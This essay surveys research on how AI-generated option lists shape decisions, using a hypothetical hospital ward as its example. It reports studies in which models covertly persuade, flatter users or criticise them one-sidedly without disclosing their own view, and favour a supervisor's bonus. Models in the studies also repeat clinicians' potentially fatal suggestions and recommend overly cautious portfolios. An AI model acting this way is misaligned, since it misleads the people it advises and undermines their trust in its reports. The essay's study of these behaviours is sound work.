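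Economists often measure the lost return by estimating what a diversified investor could have earned at the same risk. Suppose shares are expected to return five percentage points more than cash. An investor who borrowed a little to raise the index's volatility to 19.9% would expect about 6.1 points more than cash, if they could borrow at the cash rate. An investor with shares in five companies takes the same risk but expects only 5 points, a loss of about 106 basis points. Moving 7.6% of this portfolio into the index would recover about 14 basis points, while the same move would recover about 48 for someone with shares in only one company. Baldinger's average of 43 is therefore plausible if many of the users had started with very concentrated holdings or changed other investments too.

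The theory of extra options, in which choosing from a more varied list is better, doesn't seem to fit this result because an investor doesn't have to pick just one share. Random differences between options are useful to someone who can tell which option is best, but few private investors can do that with shares. Buying the index means taking every option at once. A user who replaces a collection of favourite companies with one fund has fewer items on her list and a portfolio more like other people's, but her money is in more companies.

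Other research supports this. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, cites a 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus, who found that automated investment advice improved diversification, most of all for people whose portfolios had been poorly diversified. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that language models often recommended particular index funds, such as Vanguard's or Fidelity's, even to users who hadn't asked for a product. The same tendency to repeat a standard answer makes models poor at producing varied lists, but in this case the standard answer is a good one for most people.

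Standard advice can be wrong for a particular person, though. Someone who needs their money next year should not have the same portfolio as someone saving for a distant retirement. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that web search made the portfolios suggested by all four tested models more diversified, but in every model except GPT-4o, it also made the portfolios for different clients more alike.

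A well-diversified portfolio can also be too cautious. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which nine language models and 190 professional advisers assessed the same ten fictional clients and chose among seven portfolios. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. Over 20 years, an investor could end up with as much as £42,000 less for every £100,000 invested. The usual measure of lost return would not detect this because it compares portfolios at equal risk.

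The value of a narrower choice also depends on whether the adviser recommends the right option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two imaginary index funds, one of them better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

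### How the settings compare

The results differ partly because the four fields give a model different chances to succeed.

| Setting | Were good options known in advance? | Could anyone check their quality? | How close was it to a real high-stakes decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Partly: the aircraft, weapons and tactics were known, but not the best combination | Judges could reject unworkable plans, but no battle tested the rest | Realistic time pressure in a simulation |
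| Diagnosis trials | Yes, each case had an accepted answer | Yes for diagnoses, less so for treatments | Written cases with no patient at risk, except in Nairobi |
| Giesswein | No | Not within the year | Real decisions about the company's future |
| Baldinger | Yes, diversified funds | Largely, with standard financial measures | Savings matter, but people can usually change funds later |

The clearest gains come from diagnosis and investing, where the model suggested a good answer that other people already knew but the decision-maker had missed. This is a real benefit, because an option from a textbook is still new to someone who hadn't considered it. It also suits what language models do best, since they are trained on textbooks and tend to repeat what is in them.

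At Giesswein, no textbook contained the answer, and the executives found the unguided suggestions clichéd. This is weak evidence that models do worse when a decision depends on local detail, because the lack of a textbook answer also makes any improvement hard to measure. A model could have suggested an excellent use for the Austrian factory, and no one could have proved it was excellent.

Deciding the future of a community hospital falls between these cases. Other towns have turned wards into care homes or sent nurses to patients' homes, so a model could suggest options that have worked elsewhere. But whether a care company would come to Rothbury is a local question, more like Giesswein's. The commissioners could check each suggestion for staffing and cost, as the DASH judges checked plans for viability, but they would still have to decide what mattered most to the town.

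The commissioners would have gained little from speed, the most dramatic result from the Air Force. A pilot may need a new plan within a minute, but the commissioners, like Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis, had time to compare their options. They could have waited for a slower model and still had time to check its best suggestions.

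## How an AI's list influences the choice made from it

However much time commissioners have, they can only compare the options in front of them. Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over the choice, even without a vote. Suppose nine commissioners are deciding what to do with the Rothbury ward, and each has a fixed order of preference:

- four want to reopen the ward, with a care home second and the wellbeing centre last
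- three want the centre, with a care home second and the ward last
- two want the care home, with the centre second and the ward last

Each votes for the option they like best on the list, and the option with the most votes wins.

| Options on the list | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, care home, centre | 4, 2, 3 | Ward |
| Ward, centre | 4, 5 | Centre |
| Ward, care home | 4, 5 | Care home |

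The care home comes last when all three options are on the list, but leaving it out changes the winner from the ward to the centre. An adviser who knows the commissioners' preferences can produce any of the three results without changing anyone's mind. Political scientists call this agenda control. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried it on their own flying club, arranging the agenda for a vote on new aircraft so that members chose the fleet the two of them wanted.

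When a person decides alone, there is no voting rule to exploit, but the AI's list can still leave out a good option. In the random-draw model, removing one of five options at random lowers the expected value of the best remaining option by 0.13 standard deviations, while removing the best one lowers it by 0.67. Either way she sees four plausible options, and reading them more carefully won't show her that a fifth is missing or what it was.

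Being on the list also brings an option more attention. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), an analysis of browsing and chatbot records, reports that AI assistants can move people towards brands they had shown no interest in before the assistant named them.

### Promoting some options over others

An advisor can also steer a choice while leaving every option available. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. Some participants used a search page, and the rest used a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

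| How the researchers promoted the books | Participants who chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

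The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Choosing at random would have produced a promoted book 20% of the time. Compared with that, a book's position in the list made little difference, but what the chatbot wrote about it made a large one. Readers of an AI's list should probably worry less about which option comes first than about which gets the warmest description. But choosing a free e-book is a minor decision, the chatbot had been instructed to sell, and commissioners who know the town would be harder to persuade.

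Models can lead people astray without any such instructions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) define "rhetorical misalignment" as presentation that leads people to worse decisions than they would make if they used the same information rationally. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. They changed 27.58% of them. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but 2.81% of all answers went from right to wrong.

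The 27.58% figure does not isolate the effect of wording, because the analyses also contained facts and arguments, and some people would have changed their answers on a second look anyway. Participants' explanations suggest that emphasis sometimes mattered. One participant said they dropped a correct answer about a patient with earwax because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, although the patient reported hearing well. But participants wrote their explanations after seeing the correct answers, so hindsight may have influenced them.

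To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues kept the facts the same and had a language model simulate two readers, one reasoning by probabilities and the other showing common human biases. The two readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 wrote the text and on 14.6% when a small Llama model from 2024 did. If the simulated readers resemble real ones, wording alone is a minor danger with stronger models, at least on questions with one right answer. It could matter more in a decision about a hospital ward, because no fact settles whether people should think of the plan as "a modern community hub" or "the loss of 12 beds".

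### Who should list options first

People who see examples before thinking of their own ideas often come up with similar ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites older experiments in which product developers who saw existing products produced fewer and less novel ideas.

The most direct test with a language model is small. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half only after writing three ideas of their own. Those who started with their own ideas finished with an average of 5.57 ideas, against 3.87 for those who started with the model (p = 0.063). Their ideas were also less similar to the model's (0.65 on a similarity measure, against 0.90).

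Part of this gap comes from the design. People in the own-ideas-first group spent over two minutes longer on the task. At the other group's pace, that extra time would have produced about 0.9 more ideas, roughly half the difference. Some of the lower overlap was also inevitable, because the own-ideas-first group couldn't copy the model's ideas before seeing them. Because everyone eventually had access to the model, the experiment can't show whether starting with AI is worse than having none.

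Studies of visual design have found conflicting effects of AI help on fixation. According to *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), Hou and colleagues found in 2025 that AI help made designers less fixated, while Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found in 2024 that it made people more fixated and gave them fewer, less varied ideas. Participants in the 2024 study designed a chatbot avatar. *Inkspire* (2025) reports that they did worse with an image generator than with an image search engine or no help, and describes people copying keywords from the design brief into their prompts.

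How people use the suggestions seems to matter, as well as when they see them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with automatic AI suggestions said they stopped developing their own ideas and started judging the model's, which took less effort. One writer typed fast to keep the suggestions from appearing. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025), sessions produced the most new ideas when the writer and the AI built on each other's ideas, nearly as many when the writer worked fairly independently, and the fewest when most ideas came from the AI. The researchers grouped the sessions this way afterwards, so writers who had plenty of ideas may have been more likely to contribute.

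When a question has a right answer, seeing the AI's list first may help. In the trial of GPT-4 as a first or second opinion, Everett and colleagues found that total scores barely differed, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Staying close to a list helps if the list is usually right, but it is dangerous when the list is wrong and the reader is in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists' judgements moved moderately towards an AI's, and moved further under time pressure.

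### When the model sees the person's list

Doctors who used the model second also gave it their own answers, and it tended to repeat them. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the model's list 48% of the time when it had them, compared with 3% when it didn't. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for independent agreement.

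Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's list of diagnoses affects the list an AI produces. They used 61 published cases and eight models at various reasoning settings, for 21 combinations of model and setting. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely on average to include it in their own. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at the higher reasoning settings. An expert's list that contained the right diagnosis raised inclusion by 20.4 points, but the models may just have copied it.

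The models also repeated bad advice. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the clinician's proposed next steps that expert raters thought could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. A hospital board that filtered options this way would remove some bad ones, but also the unusual suggestions that a model makes only occasionally.

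In tests with three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to a misleading list. Withholding the list from the model is even simpler. Simon and Siebert's four-step procedure has people and the model write separate lists, and these results suggest that the model should finish its list before it sees theirs.

### Lists of twenty options

A long list may put people off choosing. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stand in a grocery shop. About 30% of customers who stopped at the stand bought a jam when it offered six, compared with 3% when it offered 24. Later experiments often failed to find this effect, known as choice overload. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between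 studies.

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman explained many of those differences in a 2015 analysis of 99 results. They found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, and they have to choose rather than browse. A board considering twenty uses for a ward could easily meet all four conditions, so an average effect of zero is little reassurance. But most of the experiments involved consumer goods and typically measured satisfaction, regret or whether people bought anything, so they don't show that a board would choose a worse option from twenty than from five.

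The analysis suggests two ways to make twenty options manageable. Commissioners who agree on their objectives before reading the list will be surer of what they want. They can also group the options by what each needs in order to work, choose one or two groups, and then compare the options within them, which might mean comparing four or five at a time instead of twenty.

Asking an AI to shorten the list is also risky. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers got 4.3% less value with GPT-4o, 44% less with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% less with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, and the agents tended to accept early offers. Newer models may do better, but a board could check by shuffling its list and asking again.

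### Priorities the model leaves unstated

Two advisors can agree on the facts and still recommend different things because they weigh harms differently. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated judgments of fact from the weighing of harms, using written cases of patients who might need emergency care. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed it and, in a separate conversation, whether to send the patient for care.

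Suppose missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The patient should then go whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

1 / (1 + *R*)

If *R* is 10, the threshold is about 9%, and if *R* is 1, it is 50%. A patient with a 20% chance of an emergency should therefore go if *R* is 10 and stay at home if *R* is 1. The researchers could work out the *R* a model was in effect using by finding the threshold that best fitted its decisions.

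GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all ranked patients well by likelihood of an emergency. Given one random emergency and one random non-emergency, they would assign the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. But the priority they implicitly gave to catching emergencies over avoiding unnecessary referrals varied, even between reasoning settings of the same model. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care unnecessarily. At their default settings, the other three models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily.

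When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no more unnecessary referrals. Priorities don't fully explain the missed emergencies, though. ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied it could, and the researchers could no longer test the service itself. Claude also adjusted its decisions too little to match the stated priorities, and GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly adjusted at all.

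The same kind of trade-off could affect which options a model lists. Suppose two models both estimate that a visiting-nurse scheme has a 40% chance of success at Rothbury. If the first model weights the harm of a failed scheme at four times the benefit of a successful one, it will list the nurses only if their chance of success is above 80%, so it leaves them out. The second model lists them because it weights the harm at a quarter of the benefit, which lowers the threshold to 20%. A commissioner who saw only the first list would have no sign that a value judgement had removed the nurses.

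### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user already favours. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also counts it as sycophancy when a model omits relevant concerns or alternatives because raising them would be uncomfortable. If a commissioner tells a model that she prefers the wellbeing centre and asks what else she should consider, it might give her a few weak alternatives that make the centre look good.

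Models differ in how much they defer to the user. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. It first made each model pick a side, then asked the question again in new conversations as a user who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies.

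Models can therefore also steer users away from options the users favour. When the user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user and model agreed. Of all the one-sidedly critical replies, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. The criticism may have been sound. Reasoning was also off or at its lowest setting, so models that reason for longer might give more balanced answers.

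Sycophantic advice can still be informative. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. People with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not reverse it.

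However, the tasks gave people a fixed range of choices, so users could see a biased argument and discount it, which they can't do with an option that a model never mentions. None of these experiments involved asking a model for alternatives to a plan the user liked. The nearest evidence is that models copied clinicians' lists and sometimes dropped the right diagnosis.

A model in an organisation may also favour its boss. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, how much a fictional company should spend on research or marketing. The prompts said that the model reported either to the chief executive or to an external auditor. When profits were slightly below the target for the chief executive's bonus, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, and those reporting to the auditor by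 4.3%. The 3.8-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

A follow-up with four models gives clearer evidence. Cuts grew by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. In the main experiment, the eight models had explicit instructions to be objective, and three showed no sign of favouring the chief executive's bonus. A company that gives its planning model a long description of who the model works for may be unintentionally biasing its list of options.

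Users may not push developers to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. But Conlon and Schwardmann found less demand for their more sycophantic chatbot, so people may already get about as much flattery as they like.

### The same advisor for many institutions

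Advocates of AI decision support think governments and public bodies have a lot to gain from it. A small group of health commissioners can't employ specialists in care homes, rural transport and home nursing, but it can consult a model trained on writing about all three. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a broader argument in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought. They expect advances in AI to create dangerous problems, and want tools that improve judgement and coordination to be ready in time to help. The evidence from medicine supports a more modest claim, that a model can supply an option that specialists know and the decision maker doesn't.

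Critics worry that institutions will depend on the same few models. In a 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all use one algorithm to screen applicants can make worse hires overall than if each relied on its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any single employer.

Shared blind spots create a similar conflict between one institution's interests and everyone's. Suppose each of ten hospital boards has a 30% chance of overlooking the best kind of option, independently of the others. On average, three boards overlook it, but the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose they all use one model, which has a 10% chance of leaving the option off every board's list. The average number of boards that overlook it falls from three to one, but there is a 10% chance that no board finds it. If the boards made their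 lists independently, one that missed the option could learn about it from the others. An inspector who reviewed the boards' work with the same model would probably miss it too.

This example exaggerates how independent human lists are. Boards hire the same consultants and follow the same Treasury guidance, so they already share blind spots. Using models from several companies would help only to a limited extent, since their answers are also similar. The critics' case is strongest where simultaneous failures are much worse than scattered ones, as in banking or pandemic planning. The advocates' case is stronger for a single board with a poor list.

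### Which safeguards work

Warning people about bias does not protect them much. In the e-book experiment, a warning and labels lowered the share who chose promoted books by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

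Having people list their own options before consulting the AI probably preserves ideas they would otherwise drop, though the best test had 60 participants and its result fell just short of statistical significance. Listing options first did not make doctors more accurate, and it can backfire if they show the model their list. A commissioner could write her list privately, describe the problem to the model without stating her preference, and then compare her list with the model's.

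The evidence for using several models is mixed. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that pooling product ideas from different companies' models nearly restored the diversity of human ideas, but AlgorithmWatch's comparison of historical events found little benefit from a second company's model. A second model may be more useful for exposing a slant. Grok pushed its own view on policy questions where GPT-5.6 Terra followed the user, so a commissioner who asked both could notice that the advice depended on the model. But if she tells several deferential models which option she likes, their agreement is not evidence for that option.

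Stating objectives has the best evidence, because in the triage study it changed what capable models recommended. The objectives have to be specific. The models in So and Imas's study favoured the chief executive's bonus despite a general instruction to be objective, and a general disclosure of the conflict of interest did not eliminate the effect. "A failed six-month trial would be acceptable, but a patient left without care overnight would not" gives a model more information than "be balanced". Even specific objectives can only change how a model judges the options it thinks of.

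Asking what is missing from a list is largely untested with language models. It works on people. Bond and colleagues' students found several more objectives after being warned that their lists were probably half complete. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) found that a model's role in a decision can change its output, so asking for a critic might produce different options from asking for an assistant. The model could also question the user. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less varied when the model led or made suggestions, but not when it asked questions. But questions only help people who try to answer them, and some writers in the 2025 study of AI-assisted sessions turned a questioning assistant's prompts back into ready-made sentences.

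A model asked to find gaps in its own list still relies on the training that may have caused them, so it is worth also asking people who know the place and don't depend on the model, such as ward staff, patients and residents.
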